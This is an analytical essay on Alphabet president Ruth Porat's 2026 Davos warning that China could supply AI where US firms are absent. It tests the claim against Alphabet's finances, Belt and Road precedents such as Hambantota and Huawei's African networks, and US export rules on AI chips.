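# Ruth Porat's warning that China could fill an AI power vacuum

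## What Porat said at Davos and what the claim assumes

Ruth Porat is president and chief investment officer of Alphabet and its main business, Google. On 20 January 2026, during the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, the news site Semafor reported her warning that China will supply artificial intelligence to other countries if the United States and its companies do not. Semafor called this gap an "AI power vacuum". The phrase describes a situation in which a country wants AI technology but no American supplier is available or willing to provide it.

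Porat's warning is part of a dispute over how freely the United States should let its AI technology go abroad. American companies and their allies lead in AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The US government can block a sale by refusing an export licence, which a seller needs before sending a controlled product to a given country or buyer. Officials who favour tight limits want to keep control of the technology. Companies that sell it reply that customers refused by one supplier will go to another. Porat's remark is a brief version of that argument, and it can be checked against what governments do when they cannot get what they asked for.

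Porat joined Google in May 2015 from the investment bank Morgan Stanley, where she had been chief financial officer, and ran Alphabet's finances until July 2024, according to the World Economic Forum's biography *Ruth Porat*. She took on her present post in September 2023, according to Fortune's *Ruth Porat*. The post includes overseeing Alphabet's investment arms and talking regularly with policymakers and regulators about the company's business. Her work therefore includes meeting heads of state on behalf of a company that sells to governments.

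### The interview

*China could fill AI power vacuum, Google’s Porat warns* (Goswami, 2026) covers the interview in three paragraphs. Porat spoke with Ben Smith, Semafor's editor-in-chief, at Semafor Haus, the site's venue in Davos. The article quotes her directly only twice, and both times she was relaying what others had told her. She said that any head of state she meets tells her, "We will not miss this digital transformation." The same leaders say that they "would like to work with the US", then add, "If the US is not here — we will work with China." She named no leader or country.

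The rest is Semafor's wording. The article opens with a paraphrase of Porat's warning that a vacuum could emerge if the United States and its companies "don't move fast enough to compete globally", and that China would fill it. Porat may have used the word "vacuum" herself, but Goswami did not put it in quotation marks. Goswami also drew the comparison with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, writing that China was ready with money and expertise when the United States pulled out of countries or refused to fund airports and bridges. Goswami cautioned that although AI executives broadly share the concern, there is "a bit of political expediency at work", citing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had been raising the alarm about China for months.

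The paraphrase describes being too slow, whereas the quotation describes not being "here". Companies can fix slowness themselves, but not being "here" could equally result from a law, an equipment shortage or a commercial decision that a country is too small to bother with. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and it is unclear from the quoted words which one Porat had in mind.

Porat spoke on an official Forum panel the day the article appeared, and Digital Watch's *Where Can New Growth Come From?* (2026) has the transcript. Asked how AI was helping growth, she said that in the global south she hears from every head of state "I must be a part of this digital transformation", for the sake of health, education and crisis management as well as the economy. A prime minister in southeast Asia had asked her whether AI could improve the lives of the country's poorest people, who were farmers.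 She said it could, and mentioned a pilot project in India. She did not mention China in that answer. Governments are eager in both of her accounts, but the threat to go to Beijing appears only in the one she gave Semafor.

Accounts differ on how widely others at Davos shared the worry. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), from the same day, reported that technology executives described AI as a powerful force in the struggle between major economies such as the United States and China. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compared AI chips to nuclear weapons. But in Asia Society's *Another Continent, Another Planet* (2026), an attendee who spent the week at panels and receptions outside the official forum was struck by how little people talked about China. The two accounts are compatible, since rivalry with China may have mattered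 more to people who sell AI than to others in Davos.

### The same argument in 2025

Porat had been making this case for at least a year. On 21 January 2025, also at Davos, she said in an interview for Bloomberg's *Alphabet CIO Porat Warns US Lead Over China on AI Not Guaranteed* that the United States was "probably a year plus ahead in models" and that the West was ahead in chips. She thought China was "on par" and perhaps a bit ahead in the "diffusion of basic capabilities", meaning adoption by people, firms and governments. She said it was not "a foregone conclusion" that America would keep its lead. Heads of state had told her that they preferred to work with Washington but would move forward "in the absence of the US".

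A week after the interview, the first of those quotations reappeared in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025), a story about the Chinese laboratory whose cheap model had unsettled the industry. By January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Alphabet's own AI laboratory, said China was only months behind. The two executives' estimates are rough and were made a year apart, but they clearly suggest that the gap has narrowed, which makes China a more credible supplier of models than it was when Porat first raised the matter.

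At a March 2025 summit of Stanford University's economic policy institute, SIEPR, she criticized a specific regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. Issued in the last days of the Biden administration, it capped how many advanced chips many countries, including Switzerland and Israel, could buy. SIEPR's *Google’s ‘radical rethink’* (2025) reports that she called the rule "befuddling". She argued that governments see what AI could do for schools, health care and farming, and that if American rules block them "they will find an alternative approach".

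The three versions grow more specific. In January 2025 Porat said the leaders would go ahead without the United States, in March that they would find an alternative, and in January 2026 that the alternative was China. Perhaps the leaders themselves had become blunter, or China's products had become good enough to name, or Porat had sharpened the line for an audience. Her public remarks do not show which. The Stanford version is the easiest to defend, since a country that builds its own system, or buys from a third country, has also found an alternative approach. The Trump administration withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which Porat had blamed, in May 2025, eight months before the Semafor interview. The warning she gave there must therefore rest on some other cause of American absence, or on the fear of one.

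### The AI stack

Whether the United States is "here" has no single answer for a given country, because a government buys AI in parts. It needs chips, data centres with the electricity, cooling and network equipment to keep the chips running, and data, both to train or adapt a model and for the model to work on. It also needs the model itself, security for the whole system, and applications, such as programs that nurses use to write up notes or that tax offices use to sort letters. The industry calls these layers the AI stack, and a "full-stack" offer covers them all.

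Google sells most of them. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, listed the parts of its cloud business as "chips, models, data, security, and agent platforms", the last being software for building AI programs that carry out tasks. Google designs these parts to work together, but customers can also use them separately. The company rents out Nvidia's chips alongside its own, and its software lets customers move work between the two. It also publishes a family of free models, Gemma, which people had downloaded more than 900 million times by July 2026.

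Gemma is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) and run or adapt it on their own hardware. A closed model, such as the main versions of Google's Gemini, is available only through the developer's own service or a licensed cloud provider. This difference strongly affects who can supply whom. A ministry could take a Chinese open-weight model, run it on American chips in a data centre owned by the national telephone company, and have a local firm write the application. That country would have both American and Chinese suppliers, without either side having won it.

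The reasons a supplier may be missing also differ by layer. Chips are physical goods from a handful of makers, so export licensing can keep them out of a country. A model's parameters are hard to recall once its developer has published them. An American rule can therefore leave a country without American chips but still able to download American open-weight models. A country with plenty of American chips may still prefer to run a Chinese model on them. Testing Porat's claim therefore requires identifying which layer was empty and who filled it.

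Many governments want to fill some layers themselves. Sovereign AI is AI whose data, computing or models a government keeps under national control. A state might accept a foreign model and require only that its citizens' health records stay on servers inside the country, or it might go further and train its own model. Two of Porat's fellow panellists at Davos took different positions on this. Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, spoke of a struggle for sovereignty over technology in general and promised continued support for Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models. Thomas Buberl, who runs the French insurer AXA, thought that Europe was probably not where new language models would be invented, and wanted it to concentrate on using them. The choice Porat relayed, between America and China, omits Joly's option of supporting a domestic developer.

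### Five steps

Spelled out, the warning is a chain:

1. Governments will adopt AI rather than wait.
2. Most of them prefer American suppliers.
3. Those suppliers may be absent, through law or slowness.
4. China can supply instead, and will.
5. The loss is hard to reverse.

Porat presented steps 1 and 2 as what leaders tell her and step 3 as a possibility. Step 4 is partly her claim and partly a reconstruction, and step 5 is entirely a reconstruction.

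Of the five steps, the claim that governments will not wait has the most support in Porat's own words. She said it to Semafor, on the panel and, in different words, at Stanford. This is still weak evidence, because a head of state can tell the president of Google that their country will not miss the digital transformation without committing to anything. A government that lost its preferred supplier and then shelved the project would count against this step, as would one that published a national AI plan and never funded it.

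The assumption that governments prefer American suppliers is easier to challenge. Evidence against it would include a government choosing a Chinese system over a comparable American one, or coming to see reliance on the United States as the danger. Joly, who was on the same panel as Porat, came close to the second position. She said Canada could not control what happened in Washington but could control whom it did business with, and that its government had just returned from China with a new strategic partnership. She was talking about trade in general, of which AI was only one part, but if a neighbour and ally of the United States reasons this way, the preference cannot be fixed.

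The assumption can also fail because of price. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, reported that open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones, were taking business from closed models, including Gemini, and that Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, gets 70% of its usage from outside China. Most of those users are not heads of state, and the figure does not show which countries they live in. But many presumably could have used an American model and did not. If governments behave the same way, China will gain ground even without a vacuum, and a faster or freer American export policy would not by itself prevent that.

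Porat's phrase "If the US is not here" is conditional and does not name any place where the United States is absent. At Stanford she complained of law as a cause of absence, but American companies could also be absent because they are short of equipment. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, early in February 2026, Pichai expected the company to go through the year "in a supply-constrained way". He repeated in July that supply was short, and *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win* (Lake, 2026) reports that Porat herself described Alphabet as "capacity constrained" in October. A company that cannot serve everyone has to choose, and small or poor countries may have to wait. This is an inference, since none of these statements mentions a government that Google had to disappoint. Counting countries could provide evidence against step 3. If American firms are selling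 in nearly all the places supposedly at risk, and Washington is granting the licences they need, then the vacuum is real in only a few places.

Step 4 assumes both that leaders would turn to China and that China would supply them. The direct quotation covers only the leaders' intention to work with China. It does not establish that China has enough to sell, or that Beijing would allow exports when its own companies want the same products. The claim that China "would step in" comes from Semafor's paraphrase. In January 2025, Porat herself described China as behind in both layers she compared, probably by a year or more in models and by an unstated margin in chips. A supplier that is behind may still be good enough for a customer with no better offer, provided that it can deliver. Evidence against this step would include Chinese companies bidding for foreign projects and then failing to deliver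 the hardware, or governments responding to the absence of American suppliers by turning to a third country or their own industry.

In the remarks Semafor quoted, Porat doesn't say whether the loss would last. Her warning has to assume that it would, because losing a contract is not urgent if the country can change back to an American supplier next year. The Belt and Road comparison suggests a lasting loss, since a port or a bridge stays where it was built. How well that applies to AI again depends on the layer. Replacing one open-weight model with another may take little more than a download and some testing. Replacing a data centre full of Chinese chips, and retraining the engineers who learned to program them, takes money and years. Cases of governments that changed suppliers cheaply would weaken the assumption, especially if they replaced hardware.

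All five have to hold in the same country and at the same layer for the warning to come true there. If each had an 80% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all five were right would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. The steps are not really independent, because a government that badly wants AI now is also more likely to take whatever China offers. The figure is only an illustration of how statements that are each likely can be less likely than not to all be true.

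Washington could accept every step of the argument and still keep a limit on chip sales if it judged the danger of the chips ending up in the wrong hands to be worse than losing the customer.

### Alphabet's interest

Alphabet stands to gain if people believe the warning, and it has large sums at stake. Alphabet (2026) told investors that its capital spending, which covers long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, was about $31 billion in 2022. In 2025 it was $91.4 billion, nearly all for technical infrastructure, with roughly 60% of that going on servers and 40% on data centres and network equipment. The company first forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. By July the forecast had risen to $195 billion to $205 billion, according to Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026).

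Alphabet's capital spending now exceeds the cash its operations bring in. Its free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, was $73.3 billion in all of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it was minus $5.9 billion, the first negative quarter since Google listed its shares in 2004. It was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion in June by selling new shares, and its long-term debt had more than quadrupled in a year, to about $98 billion.

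A company in this position wants as many countries as possible open to it. Servers lose value whether or not anyone rents them, and when Porat explained in October 2026 why Alphabet would keep building, she named governments among the customers whose demand justified it. Chinese models compete directly with Gemini. That month, she was asked about a forecast by Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies that cheap Chinese models would probably destroy much of the capital going into American AI. She called it "illogical" to doubt the returns when demand already exceeded what Alphabet could supply.

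The rivalry with China has also been useful to Google in other disputes. In the January 2025 interview, Porat also asked for regulation that was "aligned across geographies" and said that a patchwork of rules would put her off investing. The Justice Department was then trying to force Google to sell its Chrome browser, and Pichai had warned that the government's handling of antitrust cases could harm American leadership in technology.

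Some of this is weaker evidence of a sales pitch than it seems. Alphabet's cash flow turned negative months after the Semafor interview, and Porat had been saying much the same thing a year before the interview, when the company had cash to spare. Alphabet also cannot meet its existing orders, so it does not urgently need new ones, although it may well want them for 2028.

Google's commercial interest has no bearing on whether Porat's claim is true, and a company that negotiates with dozens of governments may know more about their intentions than an academic with nothing to sell. But the interest does affect how much weight her word can carry alone. She chooses which conversations to repeat, and they are with leaders who agreed to meet Google, a group that probably leans towards buying American. Support from other sellers adds little. Brad Smith of Microsoft, for example, has given a similar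 warning, but he has much the same reasons to give it.

The leaders had a reason to say "we will work with China" whether or not it was true, since a buyer who mentions a rival supplier may get a better price, faster delivery or help in Washington with an export licence. Porat may have reported their words accurately and still passed on a bluff. Contracts are harder to fake than private conversations at Davos, so the warning would have stronger support if a government signed with a Chinese supplier after Washington had refused a licence or American firms had declined to bid.

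## Chinese-built ports, railways and phone networks as a precedent

Governments were signing contracts of that kind for ports, railways and phone networks long before they wanted AI data centres. In the Semafor article, Goswami described a "playbook" that China perfected "decades ago" through the Belt and Road Initiative. "Decades ago" is a little early, since Xi Jinping introduced the initiative in 2013, although Chinese state banks were already lending for large projects abroad in the 2000s. The comparison is still useful because many of these projects are old enough for their results to be known.

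### How a typical project works

A project usually begins when a government wants a railway or a dam and a Chinese construction company wants to build it. The company often helps find the money. A Chinese state bank, most often the Export-Import Bank of China (Eximbank) or China Development Bank, lends to the government, and the Chinese company does the work. The government repays the loan, typically over 15 or 20 years, from the project's earnings, or from the government's budget if those earnings fall short.

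*China's infrastructure finance in Africa* (Foster, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese lenders financed African projects that other governments and private investors might have avoided as too risky. Some secured repayment against exports of oil, iron ore or cocoa. The lenders also tended to stay out of borrowers' domestic policy. That suited governments that wanted to build quickly, but it left weak planning uncorrected, and some projects relied on overoptimistic demand forecasts.

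Projects that Chinese companies build abroad no longer necessarily rely on Chinese money. Nedopil (2026), in *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1*, notes that groups of lenders, some of them international, have recently financed many of the construction contracts. In Egypt, for example, Chinese contractors are building battery storage with up to $223.5 million in loans from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development.

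### Hambantota

Sri Lanka planned a port at Hambantota, on its southern coast, before China became involved. A Canadian engineering firm finished a feasibility study in 2003, funded by Canada's aid agency, and the Danish firm Ramboll produced a second in 2006. The government then approached the United States and India, but both declined, according to *The Chinese ‘Debt Trap’ is a myth* (Brautigam and Rithmire, 2021). China Harbour, a state-owned construction company already working in the area, lobbied for the job and for Chinese finance. President Mahinda Rajapaksa, whose home district was Hambantota, had promised the port in his 2005 election manifesto.

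*Evolution of Chinese Lending to Sri Lanka Since the mid-2000s* (Moramudali and Panduwawala, 2022) draws on five of the loan agreements, obtained from Sri Lanka's finance ministry. China Harbour and a partner signed a $361 million construction contract in March 2007, and in October Eximbank agreed to lend $307 million, or 85% of the price. The interest rate floated at 0.9 percentage points above LIBOR, a market benchmark, which made it about 6% at the time. That was not excessive for a country at war, and Sri Lanka sold its first international bond the same month at 8.25%.

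A year later Eximbank asked to change the terms, citing its own higher borrowing costs. It offered a choice between a fixed rate of 6.3% and a floating rate 2 points above LIBOR. The finance ministry recommended the fixed rate because it was predictable, and accepted the revision because "finding alternative financing for such a large project is not an option". LIBOR then collapsed in the financial crisis, averaging 1.1% in 2009. At that level, interest under the original formula would have been about 2%, or $6 million a year on the full loan, compared with about $19 million at the fixed rate. With a second lender available, Sri Lanka might have held Eximbank to the original formula. Porat's warning is about what America loses by staying away, but its absence may also have cost the borrower money.

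The port opened in November 2010. Ramboll had advised waiting until it earned money before expanding it, but the government went ahead with a container terminal and in 2012 borrowed another $756 million from Eximbank at 2%. In 2016 the port took in 2.0 billion rupees, while interest alone on its loans came to 2.8 billion. The Sri Lanka Ports Authority made the repayments with revenue from its busy port in Colombo.

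In 2017 Sri Lanka's government leased the port of Hambantota to a joint venture for 99 years. According to Moramudali and Panduwawala, China Merchants Port, a partly state-owned operator, paid $974 million for 85% of the venture. Brautigam and Rithmire put the payment at $1.12 billion.

### The "debt trap" dispute

Mike Pence, then US vice-president, called this "debt-trap diplomacy" in 2018. The charge is that China deliberately lends more than a country can repay so that it can take the asset. The loan agreements give the charge little support, as none of them named the port as collateral. Sri Lanka was still making its payments when it signed the lease, and the port loans accounted for only 3.2% of its foreign debt repayments in 2016. The lease did not swap debt for ownership, because the money went into Sri Lanka's foreign reserves and the country still owed the loans. Bonds sold to international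 investors were a heavier burden than Chinese loans, although Moramudali and Panduwawala also found that China's share of the country's public foreign debt had reached 19.6% by the end of 2021, higher than the usual estimates of 10–15%.

周 (2026), in *解碼中國》因應中國「債權」擴張 援外融資成戰略競爭*, a column for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, still cited Hambantota in November as the most concrete example of China using debt to gain control of infrastructure. This is an unconvincing account of how China Merchants got the port. There is better evidence for the broader complaint about Chinese lending. Chinese banks lent heavily to Zambia when it was already deep in debt and then took a hard line over repayment, as Reddy (2026), in *How Beijing's Africa ambitions, financed by China's mega banks, triggered a crisis*, reported from documents.

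The rebuttal does not change the fact that Sri Lanka held no open tender for the lease and that the only two bidders were Chinese. The lease is also longer than earlier ones for terminals in Colombo, which ran for 35 years. China therefore gained a lasting position without setting a trap, which is enough to support Porat's argument.

It is less clear that the United States lost much by declining. A stricter lender would have had good reason to refuse a port that could not cover the interest on its loans. Some of the AI projects that American companies pass over may also be poor investments.

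### Huawei's networks in Africa

Phone networks resemble AI systems more than ports do, because they need regular upgrades and trained engineers. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, has built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks, according to *China's Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* (Akwagyiram, 2026). Good Authority attributed the same share to "some reports" several years earlier, after Washington had put Huawei on a trade blacklist, so the figure is best read as a rough sign that Huawei leads by a wide margin.

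State credit did much to create that lead. China Development Bank gave Huawei a $10 billion credit line in 2004 and another $20 billion in 2009, according to Tugendhat's *How Huawei Succeeds in Africa* (2020). This credit allowed Huawei to let phone companies pay for their equipment later. An employee of its rival Alcatel-Lucent said that if their own company died, it would be "at the hands of China Development Bank". Eximbank also lent about $2.9 billion for 49 Huawei projects in 22 African countries. It made large loans to African governments on condition that they used a Chinese company's technology, the researcher Iginio Gagliardone explained in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *China (led by Huawei) in bid to take over Africa’s telecom networks* (2021). Across all companies, Chinese lenders put $15.67 billion into African information and communication technology between 2000 and 2023, according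 to Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2024).

Huawei took market share in Africa from Ericsson, Nokia, Alcatel and Siemens with lower prices and state-backed finance, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s Digital Silk Road and Africa’s Technological Future*. In 2018 Kenya's largest operator, Safaricom, was buying from Ericsson and Nokia as well as Huawei, and its rival Airtel bought only from the two European companies. The idea of a vacuum fits this history poorly, because operators could choose European suppliers, though hardly any American ones for the core of a mobile network, and many preferred Huawei's offer. Faster action by the American government would have changed little unless it had also matched China's state-backed credit.

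Later American pressure does not seem to have displaced Huawei. Connecting Africa's *African Operators, Governments Show Faith in Huawei* reports that the 2019 blacklisting restricted the company's purchases from American suppliers and worried its African customers, who waited to see what would happen. Seven years later, Akwagyiram still found American alternatives "few and far between". Current market shares would be better evidence than an old estimate, but the outcome is unsurprising, because the blacklist made business harder for Huawei without giving African operators cheaper loans from anyone else.

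The same problem has already affected AI projects. In May 2026 Kenya's president, William Ruto, confirmed that a $1 billion data centre backed by Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, would not go ahead. Akwagyiram saw it as an example of the difficulties facing non-Chinese investors, who pay more to borrow because lenders see Africa as risky, and then have to make a profit from customers with little to spend. If that is right, the obstacle in Kenya was financial, and a looser export rule would not have removed it.

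### What China lends and builds now

By the broadest measure, the Belt and Road Initiative is larger than ever. Chinese companies signed construction contracts and announced investments worth a record $213.5 billion in 2025, up 75% in a year, according to a Griffith Asia Institute count reported in The Star's *China signs record US$213 billion of new ‘belt and road’ deals in* (2026). Nedopil counted another $126.4 billion in the first half of 2026, a first-half record, bringing the total since 2013 to $1.539 trillion. These totals cover deals rather than money spent, and they include ordinary business investments such as a $10 billion steel project in Egypt. Technology accounted for $17 billion of the half-year total, but its growth came largely from batteries and green ammonia.

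Chinese lending to African governments, which paid for many of the railways and phone networks, has instead fallen. It peaked at $28.8 billion in 2016, according to Zawya, and was $2.1 billion in 2024, according to *China pulls back on funding African projects* (Onukwue, 2026). Both figures come from Boston University's database. Defaults in Zambia, Ghana and Ethiopia had cost Chinese lenders money. Rebecca Ray of Boston University wrote for the China Global South Project that low-income countries as a group now pay China more on old loans than they receive in new ones.

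China has kept lending, however. *Chasing China* (Parks, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced $2.2 trillion in Chinese state loans and grants between 2000 and 2023, including $141 billion in 2023 alone, when the World Bank committed $92 billion. But the money increasingly goes to richer countries. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries received 88% of the lending in 2000 and 24% in 2023, and infrastructure's share of the portfolio fell from 75% to less than 25%.

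The precedent is weaker for poor countries that American companies have passed over, where Porat's warning ought to be strongest. These countries can no longer count on long Chinese state loans like the one Sri Lanka got in 2007. They may still attract Chinese companies that expect to make a profit, but American companies would also base their decision on expected profit.

Washington's main financial response has been the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC). Congress created it in 2018 to replace a smaller agency, allowed it to lend, insure investments and buy shares in projects, and initially capped its total exposure at $60 billion. That is less than half of what China committed in 2023. The gap is narrower in developing countries, where Beijing provides $1.50 for every dollar that Washington lends or gives. Parks and colleagues describe the United States and its allies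 as imitating China by cutting aid, lending on commercial terms and taking stakes in infrastructure abroad. The DFC, which mostly expects its money back, is part of that approach. It gives Washington more to offer than it had in 2007, but it would probably still have refused to finance the port at Hambantota. Finance for AI exports is a newer effort.

### Where the comparison holds

China's advantages in infrastructure were finance, speed and few political conditions, and all three could matter to a government that wants a data centre. China Harbour finished the first phase of Hambantota on schedule, within three years. Eximbank did not ask Sri Lanka to reform its economy, but the five agreements did require disputes to be settled under Chinese law by a Chinese arbitration body.

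Foster and colleagues link China's lending boom to its trade surpluses, which had left it with foreign currency to invest, and to its construction companies' push for work abroad. But China may not have AI chips to spare, and Huawei makes them under American restrictions.

The comparison is weakest on how long a buyer stays tied to its supplier. The times below are rough judgements rather than measurements.

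| What the country bought | What changing supplier involves | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Port or railway | Buying out the operator or waiting for the lease to end | Decades |
| Mobile network | Replacing equipment, usually at the next upgrade, and retraining engineers | Years |
| Data centre building | Refitting power and cooling for another maker's chips | Months |
| AI chips | Buying new ones and adapting the software that runs on them | Months to years |
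| Open-weight model | Downloading another, then adapting and testing it | Days to weeks |

Even phone operators can change suppliers. MTN, a South African operator, traditionally bought from Ericsson across the continent, but by 2018 one of its managers in Nigeria estimated that customers on Huawei equipment brought in 55% of revenue there and those on Ericsson equipment only 20%. Huawei had won over a rival's established customer, so another supplier could in principle do the same to Huawei. Huawei's training of local workers makes switching harder, however. Tugendhat counted eight Huawei training centres in Africa, and staff at the one in Nairobi estimated that they had taught about 1,000 people in 2017. A data centre full of Huawei's AI chips would tie its operator to Huawei in a similar way.

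Chips also go out of date much faster than a harbour does. A bank can sensibly lend for 15 years or more against a port, but a loan that long would outlast several generations of chips, so lenders would probably want their money back sooner. Each time the chips were replaced, American suppliers would have another chance to bid. But a government that replaced its Chinese chips early would have to pay for the new ones while still repaying the loan on the old. A ministry that downloaded a free Chinese model would have no loan to repay.

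## American limits on selling AI chips abroad, 2025 and 2026

American law can create the vacuum Porat warned about even when companies want to sell AI chips, unlike at Hambantota, where the United States chose not to pay. Washington has twice tried to limit chip sales to countries that are neither its closest allies nor under embargo. It dropped the first attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, before anyone had to comply. The second took effect on 19 November 2026, and governments in Southeast Asia are still working out how to respond.

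### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a licence to export AI chips. It announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The text, available in a database of AI laws as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, then eased that requirement according to the buyer's country. There were three tiers:

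- The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and France. Companies based there could buy chips for use there without a licence or a cap.
- The middle tier covered most of the world. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and would refuse them after that.
- The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS would normally refuse a licence for any quantity, as it already did.

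A company's home country mattered as well as the location of its data centre, so a Chinese company's branch in Germany fell into the bottom tier. The tiers also split the European Union, with Spain and Italy in the top tier and Poland and Greece in the middle one.

One aim of the AI diffusion framework was to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that he also wanted the data centres that train the most advanced models to stay in the United States and closely allied countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025) explains that location worried officials because companies build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and such places may not share American priorities or be able to keep Beijing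 out. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS listed dangers including military uses, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

### The cap in Nvidia chips

BIS set the cap in "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models at the time, does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,832. A middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, which gives:

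790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), rounded the cap to 50,000 chips. A chip twice as fast counted twice toward the cap, so a country buying newer models might have reached it with 25,000.

There were several ways to get more:

| Buyer | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
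|---|---|---|
| Any single buyer, per year, with no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same country after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Trusted company in one middle-tier country, over two years | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

Small orders did not count against the national cap, so thirty universities and hospitals that each bought the maximum would have added another 51,000 H100s in one year. Purchases by trusted companies did not count either, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. To earn that status, a company had to meet demanding standards for the security of its chips, data, staff and suppliers.

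Big American cloud companies could apply for a separate, worldwide status. They would have had to keep at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and at least 75% in the top tier as a whole, with no more than 7% in any one country outside it. A company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s could thus have put 140,000 in Switzerland, nearly three times the Swiss cap. It could have done the same in two more middle-tier countries, leaving only 4% of its chips for the rest of that tier.

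Fifty thousand H100s is a large number for most governments. If each chip does 10^15 16-bit operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, together they could carry out 10^26 operations in about 58 days. BIS chose 10^26 training operations as the threshold above which it would also control the parameters of closed models, but not open-weight ones. A country at its cap could in principle have trained a model of that size, but only by using nearly all its chips for two months.

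### Objections and withdrawal

Porat's complaint at Stanford that the rule was "befuddling" applies to some buyers more than others. A Swiss bank that rented computing from Google would probably have noticed little, but a Swiss company that wanted to own 60,000 chips would have needed trusted status or an agreement between the Swiss and American governments. The rule restricted countries that wanted sovereign AI on their own hardware more than those content to rent from an American cloud. Google also had reason to object, because the worldwide limits would have restricted where it could build.

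In *Winning the AI race*, his testimony to a Senate committee on 8 May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the Trump administration to remove the caps. He supported security standards for data centres to keep chips from being diverted to China. But he said customers in middle-tier countries now feared losing access to American technology and might turn to alternatives. He compared the danger to Huawei's success in telecoms and reported that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips.

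Smith did not name a customer that had switched. He also predicted that Chinese subsidies would struggle to match the scale of American private investment, which makes the danger seem smaller. His point about the caps was that this investment can only help if companies are free to place it. Nvidia, which had the most chips to sell, called the rule misguided on the day it was announced and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security.

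The White House wanted much the same outcome as the rule's critics, and said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Officials pointed out that the great majority of orders were small enough to need no licence, and that publishing limits for three years gave industry some predictability. They also saw the caps as leverage, because a government could double its allowance by aligning its export controls with Washington's.

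This defence depends on buyers having no other supplier. A government will accept American conditions for another 50,000 chips if it can't get them elsewhere, but it may not if Huawei can supply them. That assumption was probably sound in early 2025, when even Porat thought the West was ahead in chips, but it would have become riskier each year as Chinese chips improved.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Before that date, BIS told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. No country reached a cap, so the episode provides no evidence on whether buyers turned away by Washington go to China, though some buyers told American companies they might. Two of the capped countries on Smith's list, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, later obtained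 American licences for large purchases.

### How chips reach Chinese companies

Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced American chips can get access to them in two main ways. They can have a front company buy the chips in a third country and ship them on illegally, or they can rent the chips over the internet from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

Smuggling chips plainly breaks American law, but the law on renting them was less clear. BIS's powers cover exports, and nothing physical moves when an engineer in Shanghai logs in to a server in Johor. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a widely perceived gap in those powers, known as the "cloud loophole". The House of Representatives voted to close it on 12 January 2026. By then, renting had become an easy option for companies that could not import chips,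 according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

The most prominent suspected case of diversion is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that buys from Nvidia. American investigators are looking into whether Chinese buyers used it to get around the controls. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Assuming a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, six times the old national cap. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its obligations under American law extremely seriously.

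Malaysia is investigating Megaspeed's local unit. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that the government had received no evidence of data centre tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules. "We cannot simply accuse," he said (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). A day later, a deputy minister told parliament that customs and enforcement agencies would help review shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

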